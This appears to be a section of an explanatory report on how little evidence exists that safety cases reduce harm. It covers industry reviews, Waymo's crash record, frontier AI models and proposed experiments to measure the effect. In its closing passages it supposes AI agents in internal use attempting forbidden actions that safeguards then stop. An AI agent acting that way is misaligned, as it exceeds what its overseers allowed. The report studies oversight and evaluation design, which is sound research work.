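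A lack of evidence that safety cases are effective was one of the common themes in a review of the car, aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) drew on this review in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* Experts in each industry surveyed its literature over about three months in 2011, and other experts checked their work. Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals use safety cases to explain their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that they are acceptable. They fear that where safety management is still weak, a regulatory document could encourage staff to tick boxes.

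In a 2017 study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined whether assurance cases work. They drew seven claims from the literature and interviews, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call this the main work on the value of safety cases, but point out that it relies entirely on published literature and on what interviewees said about themselves. That literature contained very little systematic research.

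### How a safety case is supposed to help

Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, and warn that supporters of the method risk "a crisis of legitimacy". They have no obvious motive to understate its value, since they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of it. They add that the poor evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Few real safety cases are public, companies rarely share data, and hardly anybody funds this kind of research. Most other safety activities have no better evidence to support them.

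They also argue that researchers should test how a safety case changes what people do, as well as whether it is associated with better results. The sources above suggest at least five ways it could help:

| How a safety case might help | Evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it exposes hazards and assumptions | Some hospital teams found unknown hazards, and three of nine software practitioners reported more rigorous thinking | That the same hours spent only on hazard analysis would have found less |
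| Expecting a review makes the writer more careful | Some offshore managers said that it did | That cases with a reviewer are better than cases without one |
| The reviewer finds faults the writer missed | HSE's notes led operators to make changes | That ordinary inspections would have missed those faults |
| A clear structure helps makers and regulators understand each other | Seven of nine software practitioners said that it did | That it leads regulators to better decisions |
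| A single account of the risks directs money to the worst ones | Offshore managers said that it did, and hospital teams used it to ask for help | That the spending prevented more harm than it would have elsewhere |

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. If the main benefit comes from writing the argument, a company that has a consultant or language model write it may lose most of that benefit, whereas who writes the first draft matters much less if the benefit comes mainly from review. In discussing automation, Habli and colleagues similarly say that the manual work in safety cases, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be what makes engineers understand their system.

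They also want researchers to compare rival explanations, including unflattering ones. A safety case takes at least some money and attention from other work, so it should be compared with other uses of the same effort. One alternative is a detailed set of rules for a particular industry, which engineers follow without constructing their own argument.

### Waymo's crash record

The best outcome data for learned systems concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2023 the company described its approach to safety cases, in which the top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The argument groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road or the running of the service. The approach also includes a separate assessment of the case's credibility. The description explains the method but does not give outsiders all the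 evidence to check.

In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes of the company's cars with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of January that year. Their rate of injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Their rate of intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated was 91% lower (76% to 98%). The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which the cars were significantly worse than people.

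This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because it concerns injuries on real streets. But the researchers work for the company, and the human rate is partly an estimate because people don't report all their minor crashes. The distance is also too short to conclude much about deaths. At the American average for 2013, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and more than half of stretches that long would have none.

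Even a perfect safety record would not show that Waymo's safety case made its cars safer. Waymo also has expensive sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and years of testing, and it has expanded slowly from one area to the next. A company that cautious would probably have written a careful safety case too, so the safety case may only reflect that caution. Measuring its effect would require a second fleet with the same cars and staff but no safety case. Likewise, the loss of a Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case does not show that safety cases make aircraft more dangerous.

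### Frontier models

There is almost no outcome data showing whether these methods make frontier models safer. Few developers have written a safety case for a real model, and reviewers could not tell whether the best-known one, Google DeepMind's, had influenced the model's release. OpenAI first described safety cases as part of its process in November 2026, within weeks of adding new monitoring, pausing its most advanced training and signing agreements with outside assessors. If it has fewer incidents in 2027, nobody will be able to tell which of these changes was responsible.

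Waiting for accidents would take too long to show whether these methods work. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, and writing safety cases halves that chance. A study with an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 430 developer-years with safety cases and another 430 without. With five developers in each group, it would take 86 years, and the models would change greatly within the first two or three.

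Experts therefore have to rely on judgement, and they disagree. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the four families of safety arguments, expects safety cases to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly. Trying to write them made him pay more attention to failures too rare to appear in evaluations. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, shares Leveson's worry about bias and expects safety cases to make people's thinking less clear. He also thinks they would have little influence on companies, especially the less responsible ones.

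Greenblatt and Clymer are closer on what developers should do now. Both prefer reports that describe a model's risks to documents that try to prove it safe. Greenblatt doubts that companies could make a strong safety case if very powerful AI arrives within about four years, or that they would voluntarily slow down if they couldn't. Clymer thinks companies could already make a good argument about some kinds of misuse, but not about AI far more capable than people. Buhl and colleagues are more favourable to safety cases. They note that most practitioners in other industries consider safety cases effective, but accept that there is little empirical evidence for this and that a poor case can give false assurance.

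### Holding tests to the same standard

The evidence on whether test-driven practice reduces accidents is no better. Nobody has compared the harm caused by models from developers who run many evaluations and from developers who run few. Such a study would have the same problem as the Waymo comparison, because developers who test a lot are probably careful in other ways too.

The evidence of intermediate effects is better. Tests regularly find faults that developers then fix, and they can repeat the test to see whether the fix worked. OpenAI's study of how models heed warnings found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, which is direct evidence that one test measured something relevant. But nobody has checked whether systems with better safety cases have fewer accidents.

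But a fault found in testing, like one of HSE's notes, shows only that the activity found something, not how much harm the fault would have done. Testing has also had failures at least as embarrassing as those of safety cases. Uber's and Cruise's cars had both driven a great deal before the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco.

Both approaches use tests, so the practical question is what the hazard analysis and the argument add, and whether that is worth the effort. A team with six months to spare could write a safety case or do six more months of red-teaming. No study has compared these two uses of the time.

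### A study that could settle more of it

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether a structured argument helps reviewers. Researchers would assemble all the documents on an invented product, such as the braking car, and plant ten serious flaws in them. They might leave a hazard off the list or use track trials of an older version of the software. Only some reviewers would receive the argument, so the flaws would have to be in the system or its evidence, where every reviewer could find them.

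An engineer unaware of the flaws would then write a safety case from these documents. The researchers would randomly assign experienced reviewers to three groups and give each group the same number of hours. The first group would receive only the documents, the second would also receive the argument in ordinary prose, and the third would receive the documents and the same argument as a GSN diagram. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the notation helps, and comparing both with the first would show whether having an argument helps at all.

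Suppose reviewers find four of the ten flaws on average without an argument and five and a half with one, and individual scores have a standard deviation of two. A study with about 28 reviewers in each group would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding 84 qualified people would take some effort, but it would cost a tiny fraction of what the offshore industry spent on its safety cases.

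Each reviewer should also decide whether to approve the product. Some should receive a version without serious flaws, so that the researchers can count false alarms. This would test the objection that safety cases encourage bias. Reviewers with a well-written argument might find more small flaws and still be more willing to approve a dangerous car, in which case the number of flaws found would be misleading.

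Measuring the benefit of writing a safety case would take a different experiment. Researchers could give several teams the same unfinished system and the same budget. Half the teams, chosen at random, would write a safety case alongside their tests, and the others would spend all their time on testing. Independent engineers would then look for dangerous faults in the finished systems, without knowing which teams had written safety cases. Using expert teams would be expensive, so researchers might have to begin with students and simple systems, and the results might not apply to a car or a frontier model.

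A large AI developer could run a more realistic trial on its own internal uses of AI agents. It could require a short safety case for half of them, chosen at random, and keep its usual tests and safeguards for all. It could then count the uses in which a safeguard stopped an agent from doing something forbidden, rather than wait for serious incidents. If this happened in 20% of uses without a safety case and 10% of those with one, about 200 uses in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

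The counts should come from automatic logs, since people who have just argued that an agent is safe may be slower to report that it is not. Writing a safety case for one agent may also change how engineers think about the next, even if that agent is in the group that doesn't need a safety case. The developer would therefore do better to assign whole teams to one group or the other, although this would require more uses to get an equally clear result.
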